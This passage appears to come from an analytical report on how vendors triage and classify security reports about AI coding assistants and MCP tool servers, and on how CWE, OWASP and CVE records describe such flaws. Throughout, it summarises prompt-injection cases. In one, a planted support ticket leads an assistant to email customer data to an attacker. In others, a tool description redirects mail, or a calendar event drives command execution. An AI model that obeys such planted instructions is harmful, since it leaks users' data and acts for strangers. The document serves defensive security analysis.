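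LayerX has the better case on that question. The user had agreed that Claude could read a calendar and run commands, but would not have known from either permission that anyone who could add an event to the calendar could now choose the commands. Anthropic also advised users to take the same care with MCP servers as with other third-party software, but more care at installation would not have helped here, because neither tool was malicious.

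The argument also depends on people reading what they approve. For *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people, most of them developers or researchers. Nine admitted that they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after using MCP a few times. Five habitually turned on settings that approve everything automatically. At most 18 of the 20 were familiar with MCP, so the nine were at least half of those who had used it.

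One participant, a developer with a security background, said they checked the first couple of requests, then found this "troublesome" and approved everything. They had been the only participant to spot all four malicious servers in an earlier task, so expertise evidently doesn't prevent fatigue.

That task used a mock site for finding MCP servers. Participants picked servers for a travel assistant before they knew that four of the 13 were malicious, and 15 of the 20 participants included at least one malicious server. They chose about three each, and someone picking three at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so the participants did no better than chance. They had nothing to lose on a mock site and may take more care with their own machines. The interviews are also a small sample of people describing their own habits, but people seldom exaggerate their carelessness to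 a researcher.

In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic lists measures against "prompt fatigue", such as letting users allow frequently used safe commands in advance. This should help users concentrate on the remaining requests, but they also won't be asked to approve an allowed command when it comes from an attacker's text.

Many applications don't show the user an approval request. Majeed and colleagues found that the most common arrangement in open-source MCP applications, used by 40% of them, was a log of tool activity and a list of enabled tools, with no approval step. The log may help explain damage afterwards, but it can't prevent it. In such an application, "the user approved it" can only mean that the user left the tool switched on, perhaps months before the attacker's text arrived.

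Vendors and researchers also disagree about how long an approval lasts. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes how a malicious change proposed to a software project could run code on a programmer's machine. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project's folder. Anthropic replied that this trust extends to anything the user later brings into the folder, including other branches, as it does in Visual Studio Code. It therefore considered a malicious change to a trusted project "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". The rule is consistent, and asking again at every change would give people more prompts to ignore. But programmers often open a stranger's proposed change to decide whether to trust it.

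A user's approval cannot cover harm that happens before the approval prompt appears. In September 2026, *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported eight flaws through which a project's Git settings could run commands in seven coding assistants. Four were still unpatched at the time. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) explains that in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Grok Build, the attacker's code could run as soon as the assistant opened the folder, before any trust prompt. Anthropic fixed the problem in Claude Code after a report in April, but it came back in June.

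Rejecting a report is right when the approval request shows exactly what will happen and the person who approves it is the one who bears the risk. A user who reads "delete the folder Invoices" and clicks "allow" has no grounds for complaint against the tool's author.

### Somebody else is responsible

1. A vendor should fix what it controls.
2. The flaw is in something that somebody else controls.
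3. Therefore the report should go to somebody else.

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* tests this argument on software its maker no longer supported. Anthropic had published a small MCP server for the SQLite database as an example for developers. The server passed text to the database without separating commands from data, which allowed SQL injection.

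In Trend Micro's scenario, a company uses the server to store support tickets. A customer submits a ticket whose text breaks out of the query that stores it and creates a second ticket already marked "open", which lets it skip the checks on incoming tickets. The second ticket contains instructions for the model. When a support worker's assistant goes through the open tickets, it follows those instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

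Anthropic archived the project on 29 May 2025, and Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the project was an archived demo and the flaw was therefore "out of scope". When Trend Micro published its findings, Anthropic had no plans to patch it.

Trend Micro concedes that Anthropic had clearly labelled the code as a reference implementation not meant for production. A company that had to maintain every example indefinitely would publish fewer. A patch would also have done little for people who had already copied the code, unless they noticed it and updated their copies.

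The copies are also the best reason to act on the report. Trend Micro counted more than 5,000. Many may never have been run, so the number doesn't show how many companies were at risk, but anyone who did run one had no other supplier to ask for help. Anthropic could have published an advisory explaining what to change without maintaining the code. The CVE Program even has a tag for flaws in unsupported products, so lack of support is a poor reason not to record a flaw, even if it is a good reason not to patch it.

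Anthropic did fix its Git server, which was also a teaching example. The difference seems to be that the company still maintained that one.

A third party sometimes repairs a server that its developer has archived. Datadog Security Labs found that Anthropic's archived server for the PostgreSQL database could run arbitrary SQL statements although it was supposed to be read-only. Datadog recommends a copy repaired by Zed Industries for people who cannot stop using the server.

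When a vendor sends a reporter elsewhere, it should be able to name somebody who can fix the problem. That is often difficult with MCP. Song and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 80% of whom thought that the sites listing MCP servers should act as gatekeepers. To see whether they do, the researchers submitted a server to three of them, with documentation stating that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and one, Glama, labelled it "safe to use". The code did nothing harmful, so a scanner could reasonably have passed it, but the sites' checks evidently missed the documentation. The sites only link to code on GitHub, so they too could say that the code belongs to somebody else.

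Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer. Cloud companies already publish such models, in which the provider typically secures the data centre and the customer decides who may log in. A model for MCP would also have to cover the combination of tools, or still no one would be responsible for preventing the calendar attack.

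Some reports do go to the wrong place. If a third party's mail server lets people in without a password, the maker of the language model can't fix it and is right to refer the reporter to the server's author.

### It needs prompt injection

1. Prompt injection is a known weakness of language models that nobody can fully prevent.
2. The attack works only through prompt injection.
3. Therefore the report contains nothing new and nothing that the vendor can fix.

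This argument appeals to maintainers for a practical reason, because an injected instruction can be phrased in endless ways and each phrasing could become a separate report about the same weakness. The OpenClaw policy therefore puts prompt injection out of scope and closes reports that rely on it alone, "without a boundary bypass". That is the right response to a report that a web page made the assistant write its summary in verse, since whoever planted the instruction gained nothing from it.

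If the stranger does gain something, the argument draws the wrong conclusion. A developer who knows that a model may follow hostile text should limit what the tool will do when that happens, just as engineers design buildings to withstand earthquakes they can't prevent. In the earlier helpdesk example, narrower permissions prevented most of the harm even though the model was just as easy to deceive.

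Some vendors already separate a tool's weaknesses from the model's. HashiCorp does this for its Vault server, and Anthropic did it when it accepted reports of flaws in its Git server.

OpenClaw's requirement that a report show a boundary bypass is reasonable when a program has boundaries. A tool with no permission checks has no boundary in its own code to bypass. A reviewer who applied the rule strictly would count a small hole in a permission check as a vulnerability, but not the complete absence of a check. A reporter can sometimes avoid this problem by pointing to a boundary in another system, such as a mail service's rules about who may open a mailbox.

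Calling the problem "known" also blurs the difference between knowing that models are vulnerable and knowing that a particular tool lets an attacker exploit that vulnerability to steal. Users of the calendar extension could have read a lot about prompt injection without realising that a calendar event could run code.

A model's resistance to most attacks isn't enough reason to reject a report either, because some attacks still succeed, and a tool that limits the damage protects the users they affect.

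### The attacker would already need access

1. An attacker who already controls something gains nothing from a flaw that gives control of it.
2. The attack in the report starts from such control.
3. Therefore the flaw adds no harm.

The software maintainer defnull makes the best case for this argument in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. defnull complains that AI-written reports often assume a breach has already happened, then present its ordinary consequences as a new flaw. One report concerned a web application that serves files from a public folder. If that folder contained a link to the system's password file, visitors might be able to read the file, but the report didn't explain how an attacker could put the link there. Another report relied on calling an internal function directly, without its usual safeguards, to show that it could fail.

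The maintainer's rule is "If preconditions cannot be explained, they should not be assumed." The post recommends asking for a demonstration of the whole attack in realistic conditions. If a report assumes careless use, the reviewer should check that the documentation is clear and the default settings are safe. If it assumes an earlier breach, the reviewer should reassess the severity, excluding harm that the breach alone would cause.

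The post allows an exception for a real bug that greatly increases the damage from another common one. Such a bug deserves a fix, though usually not a CVE. One of the post's examples comes close. A server stores data in signed cookies and reads them in a way that can run code, so anyone who obtains the signing key can run programs on the server. The maintainer blames the leaked key, but the design made the breach worse, whether or not it deserves a CVE. With a safer format, the same leak would only have let the attacker forge cookies.

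One way to judge a report is to compare what the attacker can do before and after using the flaw. A malicious local server can already run any code on the user's machine, as MCP's security policy states. A remote server starts with much less access, since it can send text to the client but its code runs on a different machine.

According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, let a remote server run commands on a developer's Windows machine. When a developer signs in to a remote MCP server, the server supplies the address of a login page. On Windows, OpenCode passed this address to a helper that built a command around it without making sure the system would treat it as plain text, so a command inside the address would run too.

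This was an implementation bug, not a design flaw, and it came from a widely used package for opening web pages. The package's makers had fixed the problem after somebody reported the risk in 2023, but OpenCode was still using an older version.

Pillar Security reported the flaw privately on 29 August 2026. According to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026), the report included everything needed to reproduce the attack. A month later Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, confirmed receiving the report but said that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". It did fix the flaw on 28 September, but described the change as a reorganisation of the code for opening a browser. It published no advisory and requested no CVE, even after Pillar asked it to reconsider.

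OpenCode's security policy describes user-configured MCP servers as "outside our trust boundary". Anomaly takes this to mean that attacks from those servers are not its concern. In security, the phrase normally implies the opposite, because a program has to check any data that arrives from outside its trust boundary.

Anomaly could reply that the developer chose to add the server and had to start the sign-in. Both are true, and they make Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 look too high. But the developer had agreed only to use a remote service, not to let its owner run programs on the developer's machine. Someone malicious could also take over a trustworthy server after the developer has added it.

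Other projects have treated the same kind of attacker differently, as The Hacker News and The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) show:

| Software | What a malicious remote server could do | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote, a proxy for MCP connections (July 2025) | Run commands during sign-in | CVE-2025-6514 |
| MCP's Python development kit (September 2026) | Steal the credentials an application uses to log in elsewhere | Advisory, but no CVE by 29 September |
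| OpenCode (September 2026) | Run commands during sign-in | No advisory or CVE |

The flaws in mcp-remote and OpenCode were almost identical, so the technical details cannot explain why only one has a CVE. MCP's maintainers also published an advisory for an attack that begins with a malicious remote server. Anomaly therefore chose a threat model that the protocol does not require.

### Rewriting a report

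Reporters can't control a vendor's threat model, but they can make these arguments harder to use. Suppose that a researcher has found a problem in a company's mail tool and sends this invented report:

> The mail tool is badly designed. It has access to everything and validates nothing, so hackers could use prompt injection to steal the whole company's email. Severity 10/10.

A reviewer could close this with any of the five arguments. The researcher goes back, sets up two test accounts and writes a second version:

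> In version 2.4 of the mail server, with its default settings, any employee who can use the assistant can read a colleague's email. The company's mail system lets Ana open only her own mailbox. But the server's search tool opens any mailbox named in a request, using an administrator's account and without checking who made the request, so Ana can read Ben's private messages. The flaw can be reproduced by putting a message containing a made-up code word in Ben's mailbox, signing in to the server as Ana, and sending the search tool a request that names Ben's mailbox. The server returned the message in all 10 attempts. When Ana tried to open the same mailbox in the ordinary mail program, the mail system refused. Running each search with the user's own permissions would prevent this.

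The attacker is now an employee with an ordinary account instead of unnamed "hackers". The boundary she crossed is the mail system's own rule about who may open a mailbox, which the vendor can't dismiss as the researcher's opinion. The property she broke is the confidentiality of Ben's mail. The ordinary mail program refused to let Ana in, which shows that she had no other way to get access.

Leaving out prompt injection helps the report most. The researcher sends the request directly to the server, so the result doesn't depend on which model the reviewer uses or whether that model refuses. Ben approved nothing, and the missing check is in the server's code. The vendor could call the behaviour intended only by saying that it meant every employee to be able to read everyone's mail.

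An outsider might still exploit the flaw by sending Ana an email with hidden instructions. The researcher can add this as a second attack, naming the model and host and giving the number of successes, say seven in 20 attempts. If the reviewer can't reproduce the second attack, the first is still valid. The severity score should be lowered, because the first attack requires an account and the second doesn't always work.

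Better writing can't change the facts behind a report. If the vendor clearly says it sells the tool to investigators whose job is to search every mailbox, the second version only makes it easier to see that rejection is right. Better writing also can't bring back the maintainer of an archived project or change a vendor's threat model. Pillar's report already identified the attacker and included a working demonstration, but it led to a fix and no public record.

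It also helps less when the harm comes from a combination of tools. In Invariant Labs' experiment, one tool's description made the assistant redirect email that another tool sent. Even if a researcher named the attacker, showed the stolen message and listed every step, the mail tool's author could reply that the request was valid, and the host's maker could reply that the user had installed the hostile tool. Neither company would then have agreed to fix the problem, even though both could reproduce it.

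## How flaws are classified, and what the labels leave out

Even when a vendor accepts a report, fixes the flaw and publishes it, the public record may not show that the design was at fault. Whoever writes the record chooses labels from a catalogue, and most of the common labels describe mistakes in code. If a tool lets strangers run commands with an administrator's rights, the databases may list the flaw as command injection. Anyone who later counts design flaws will probably miss it.

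### What 295 GitHub advisories record

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 advisories that appeared in GitHub's database between January 2025 and January 2026. They found them by searching for terms such as "llm", "claude", "langchain" and "mcp". The advisories had 99 different CWE labels, of which these were the most common:

| CWE label | Advisories |
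|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 |

Deserialisation rebuilds a program's objects from stored data and, if done unsafely, can run code that an attacker has hidden in the data. All six weaknesses are older than language models, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness. Their method was very unlikely to find one, because the people who write advisories choose labels from an existing catalogue and would probably file an unfamiliar flaw under the closest match.

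An advisory has fields for the affected package, its versions, the severity and the CWE label, but none for whether a language model was involved. The researchers therefore reviewed all 133 affected packages by hand. They judged that 84 existed mainly to run or direct language models and that 33 had little to do with them. For a similar study, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a multi-agent system to sort CVE records.

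Two members of Shifat's team then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories, excluding unrelated packages, using the categories from OWASP's 2025 list. Supply chain applied to 44, excessive agency to 20 and prompt injection to 18. More than one category applied to 37.

The figure of 44 is less informative than it looks. OWASP's supply chain category covers risks from other people's models, data, tools and software packages, and every advisory in GitHub's database concerns a package that other people install. All nine advisories labelled as operating system command injection also had the supply chain label, a label that describes where the code came from but not what was wrong with it. The 20 cases of excessive agency are closer to insecure plugin design, because they involve tools or agents that can do harm.

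### One advisory from prompt to command

Shifat and colleagues use the advisory GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf to show how several categories can apply to one flaw:

1. An attacker gets text into the model's prompt (prompt injection).
2. The text influences the arguments that the model writes for a tool.
3. Nothing adequately restricts those arguments before the system uses them (improper output handling).
4. The system forwards the arguments to an interface that executes commands, with more privilege than it should have (excessive agency).

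In the sample, command injection was the label that most often accompanied excessive agency. It covers the fourth step and part of the third. It records that outside input reached a command and that the program failed to neutralise characters with a special meaning there. It leaves out the model and does not show whether the tool needed the power to run commands at all. Similarly, the label on an advisory for the package spacy-llm, code injection, is correct but does not show that the attack travels through the templates used to build prompts.

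A developer who worked only from the command injection label would stop special characters from starting a second command. Sometimes that is enough. But an attacker could still get the model to send ordinary, well-formed arguments, such as the attacker's bank account number in Mellafe Zuvic's test, and the tool would act on them with the same authority as before.

A researcher also cannot use the CWE-77 label to find the design flaws. Of the 11 advisories in the sample with that label, eight involved excessive agency and three did not.

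CWE labels have never recorded how an attacker's input arrives. A label for SQL injection doesn't show whether the attacker used a search box or an uploaded file, and developers have managed without that information. The omission matters more for language model tools because their developers may assume that every request comes from the user and not realise that the input is hostile. Web developers already expect strangers to fill in their forms.

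### When the attack needs the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, asked more narrowly whether an attack works only if the model does something. They found 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five security researchers then read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches to reconstruct each attack.

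They classified 2,772 of the vulnerabilities as unrelated to language models, which left 116. In 75 of these, the flaw was in software built around a model, but the model had no role in the attack. For example, an attacker might reach forbidden files through an ordinary request. Only the remaining 41 needed the model to act for the attack to work.

In 20 of the 41 cases, a program ran code or an expression that the model had written. In seven, it ran a database query from the model. In another seven, the model chose a tool or wrote the arguments for a privileged action. The other seven involved unsafe display or processing of the model's output. Only the third group is explicitly about tools, but OWASP's 2023 entry on insecure plugin design also covered plugins that accept raw SQL or code. On that broader reading, as many as 34 of the 41 cases could qualify.

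Four injection labels accounted for 65.9% of the 41 flaws, so even a flaw that cannot be exploited without a model usually gets an old label. About half of the 41 were critical. The paper's abstract and main text differ on how far this exceeds the share among other flaws, and people are more likely to record serious flaws.

Forty-one out of 2,888 is 1.4%, far below the 18% that Shifat and colleagues labelled as prompt injection. Shifat's team searched for terms related to language models and removed unrelated packages before sampling, while Ma's team started with everything on record for its 230 components. Ma's team also left a flaw out of the 41 when the evidence was insufficient, so the true number could be higher. The records do not contain enough information to determine it.

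The researchers also had AI agents try to repair the 116 flaws, using 20 combinations of agent and model. Sixteen combinations failed every case in at least one of three categories: generated queries, tool actions and the display of output. Each of these categories has at most seven cases. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. This is to be expected when a repair has to restrict what a tool accepts without breaking its normal function.

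### CWE's entry for prompt injection

The CWE catalogue has an entry for prompt injection. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates it to November 2024 and lists architecture and design among the stages at which the weakness can arise. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE's *CWE-1427* allows people to use the label for real vulnerabilities.

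Few have done so. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in another public vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities with the label. The most recent, from August 2026, is in a shell tool in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where prompt injection could bypass the step that asks for the user's consent.

Using the CWE-1427 label more often would make such attacks easier to find, but it could also lead developers to the wrong fix. CWE-1427 places the weakness in how the product builds its prompts, so a developer might reword the prompt, which doesn't guarantee protection, and leave the tool's permissions unchanged.

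Older CWE entries, such as CWE-441 (confused deputy), CWE-250 (running with unnecessary privileges) and CWE-862 (missing authorisation), describe the design problem better. None of these three was among the ten most common labels in Shifat's 295 advisories. The catalogue already covers much of what goes wrong in tools, but the people who write advisories seem to use these labels less often than the ones for injection.

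### What happened to OWASP's category

OWASP's "insecure plugin design" category could have kept these findings together, but OWASP dropped it in the next edition of the list. In June 2024, OWASP (2024) put 34 candidate entries to a vote. One, "Function Calling Attack", concerned functions that might expose sensitive information. Another, "Insecure Design", was mostly about people who build or use AI products without knowing enough about them. In its July newsletter, OWASP reported that agents were becoming more important and were inherently related to excessive agency.

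By late September the project had decided to drop the plugin entry. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), a planning page, marks the entry "DEPRECATE" without explanation. The page includes an objection to entry names that contain "insecure", on the grounds that a name should describe a vulnerability. That can't be the whole reason for dropping the entry, because OWASP kept Insecure Output Handling and renamed it Improper Output Handling.

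OWASP (2024) announced the new list that November and described four changes, but did not mention the removal. The project leaders come closest to explaining it in their letter at the front of the list, where they write that they expanded the entry on excessive agency because unchecked permissions could lead to risky actions when models work as agents "or in plug-in settings". The most likely reason for the removal, though none of these documents states it, is that the two entries already overlapped and "plugin" had become a dated word, since ChatGPT's plugins had closed that April.

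The expanded entry from OWASP covers some of the old examples much better than others:

| Example in the 2023 plugin entry | Nearest match under excessive agency in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All parameters in one text field | General advice to clean inputs |
| A configuration string that overrides the settings | None |
| Raw SQL or other code | Open-ended tools that fail to filter out unnecessary commands |
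| No check on whether the user may use the plugin | Acting with the specific user's minimum permissions |
| Model output treated as the user's own words | Authorisation in the system behind the tool, and human approval of high-impact actions |

The 2025 list keeps most of the advice about authority but much less of the advice about inputs. Its entry on improper output handling covers some of the rest, but that entry is about applications that pass on a model's output without checking it. No entry is written mainly for people who build tools.

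OWASP also reused the number LLM07, which in the 2025 list means System Prompt Leakage, the exposure of the hidden instructions a developer gives the model. A company that filed its findings under "LLM07" without the year would now have two unrelated problems under one heading.

In December 2025, OWASP partly revived the category with a separate top ten for AI agents, which has entries for tool misuse and for the abuse of identities and privileges. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes another entry, on human trust in agents, which includes agents that control what a person sees when asked for approval. This resembles the Cursor demonstration in which the approval dialog hid a stolen key. But these entries mainly describe what can go wrong while an agent is running, whereas the 2023 entry covered how a plugin should be built.

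OWASP (2026) published the 2026 edition of the main list on 3 August and did not restore the plugin entry. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists all ten categories, none of which is specifically about tools or plugins. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. According to OWASP, this edition also drew on thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident data match most clearly. Invicti (2026) notes that the data and the community's vote differed elsewhere. Incident data can show that tools with too much power cause harm, but not how many badly designed tools have yet to be attacked.

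### What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also describe it as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

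Neither part of the definition depends on what the product's makers intended. A mail tool that lets one employee read another's messages can qualify even if the code does exactly what its author wanted. A vendor may close a report as "expected behaviour" under its own policy, but that alone doesn't rule out a CVE.

The numbering authority whose field fits best gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, and that authority is often the product's supplier. If a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, other authorities should agree, but this rule does not cover cases where the supplier denies it. A supplier also loses its first opportunity if the only way to request an identifier comes with terms that hinder publishing a record. This could help a finder whose report is bound by a bounty programme's strict confidentiality terms.

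Under the rules, authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, which supports the CVE for mcp-shell's unrestricted default. They may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. The PowerShell server's maintainers could rely on this exception, since they state plainly in their policy that the tool runs commands.

Authorities should not count well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults as vulnerabilities. Anthropic could use this rule in its dispute with LayerX, because the user had allowed the tools to run without permission prompts. LayerX could reply that the setting's risks were not well documented.

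Getting past a filter that detects prompt injection would not usually count either, because the rules exclude ways around techniques that are inherently imperfect.

The CVE rules don't fit interference between tools well. Under them, deliberately malicious code must not count as a vulnerability, so the hostile server in the email-redirection attack can't have a CVE for being hostile. The mail tool worked as it should, which leaves only the host application. If the host's maker is the CVE authority for its own products, the maker is the first to decide whether the host has a weakness.

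According to CVE Board minutes, a CVE Program working group drafted a playbook on when AI flaws such as prompt injection should get an identifier, and emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar view. This focus on applications suits tools well, because a tool is an ordinary program with a name, a version and usually somebody who can change it.

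### Lost, or filed under a better name

One could argue that nothing important has disappeared. *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, by the security practitioner rharang, suggests renaming excessive agency "Failure to Implement Least Privilege" and praises the entry's advice to give every tool a narrow purpose and only the permissions it needs. That name is better than "insecure plugin design" for the helpdesk tool that searched 10,000 records through a service account, because it identifies what the developer should change. An injection label is just as practical for the Git server that passed unchecked text to a command line.

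Shifat's two annotators reached substantial agreement before discussing their differences, so the text of an advisory often contains enough to identify the design problem. But someone has to read each advisory to find it, and Ma and colleagues needed five people to go through their collection.

The view that the label is a better name is therefore mostly right for flaws within a single tool. The developer gets a usable description. The main loss is in the statistics, where design decisions look like coding mistakes, and this can affect how people respond. If a protocol's maintainers see 20 separate injection bugs, they may tell 20 developers to be more careful, when a safer default in the development kit would have prevented all the bugs.

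The same reading fails when the harm comes from a combination of tools. In the email-redirection attack, the mail tool needed permission to send mail and had no obviously excessive privileges. "Prompt injection" describes the attacker's method, and "supply chain" describes how the hostile server got in. Neither label identifies the decision to let one tool's description control how the model uses another. That finding can easily go unrecorded because it has no obvious place in any product's record.

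### What a missing CVE means for users

A poor label harms users much less than a missing record. A scanner can still alert a company that runs a vulnerable Git server, whether the record classifies the flaw as a coding error or a design error.

Without a CVE, that alert may never come. Keller adds in *No CVE, no problem?* that defenders use the identifiers to match advisories and patches across vendors. OpenCode's flaw has neither a CVE nor an advisory, so developers running the old version would probably get no warning. An attacker could still compare the two versions and work out what the change had fixed.

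If a flaw has a GitHub advisory but no CVE, tools that read GitHub's database can raise an alert, but tools that depend on CVE identifiers may miss it. In late September, the credential-stealing flaw in MCP's Python development kit had an advisory but no CVE.

A record of a flaw is useful even before a fix exists. About a fifth of the advisories in Shifat's collection had no fix when the researchers gathered them, but users who saw such an advisory could still remove the package or restrict its access.

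Even a complete record of a flaw that arises between tools would be hard for a scanner to use. Each tool may be harmless alone, and the combination changes whenever a user connects another server. A scanner would need data on which tools share a context, which a list of installed software does not include.

### Would extra fields help?

The simplest remedy would be a field that records whether a flaw involves a language model. Shifat and colleagues recommend using CWE labels and OWASP categories together, and Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for building AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program.

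A yes-or-no field would save researchers a lot of sorting, but people would disagree about how to fill it in. For example, if a library runs hidden code when it loads a model's file, a language model is involved in one sense, but the attack would work even if the model never generated any text. Ma's question, whether the attack needs the model to act, is more precise but takes longer to answer, because somebody has to reconstruct the attack.

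Neither question identifies a design flaw. A more useful entry would state who could supply the input, whose authority the tool used and who had to approve the action. For the helpdesk tool, it would state that any customer could supply the input, that the tool used a service account with access to every record, and that nobody had to approve the action. A reader could see the problem from those facts without knowing OWASP's categories.

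Much of this could fit into existing fields. A record can have several CWE labels, as the record for mcp-shell's container version does. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for leading AI companies that find flaws in software, requires complete CWE labelling. It also recommends recording the configuration, authentication and deployment conditions that an attack depends on. Its suggested questions include one about design, namely whether the default configuration should have exposed the function at all.

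The same pilot could exclude some design flaws, because participants should not assign a CVE to a flaw that outsiders can reach only in an unsupported kind of installation. If a vendor declared public installations like LangFlow's unsupported, a flaw that puts real users at risk could go without a CVE.

Any new field would also add work when workloads are already rising. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026 when Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported on the surge in vulnerability reports. If a new field took five minutes per record, it would add nearly 600 hours of work for GitHub alone. Participants at a July meeting also reported sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026).

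A compulsory field for every record would therefore be hard to justify, since most software has no connection to language models. An optional field for AI tools would be less of a burden, and someone other than the vendor could fill it in. The CVE Board has discussed a pilot in which third parties add their own data to existing records, with coordination so that projects are not taken by surprise. Researchers who already label advisories by hand could publish their labels this way, even when a vendor would rather not describe a flaw as a design problem, but only for flaws that already have a record.
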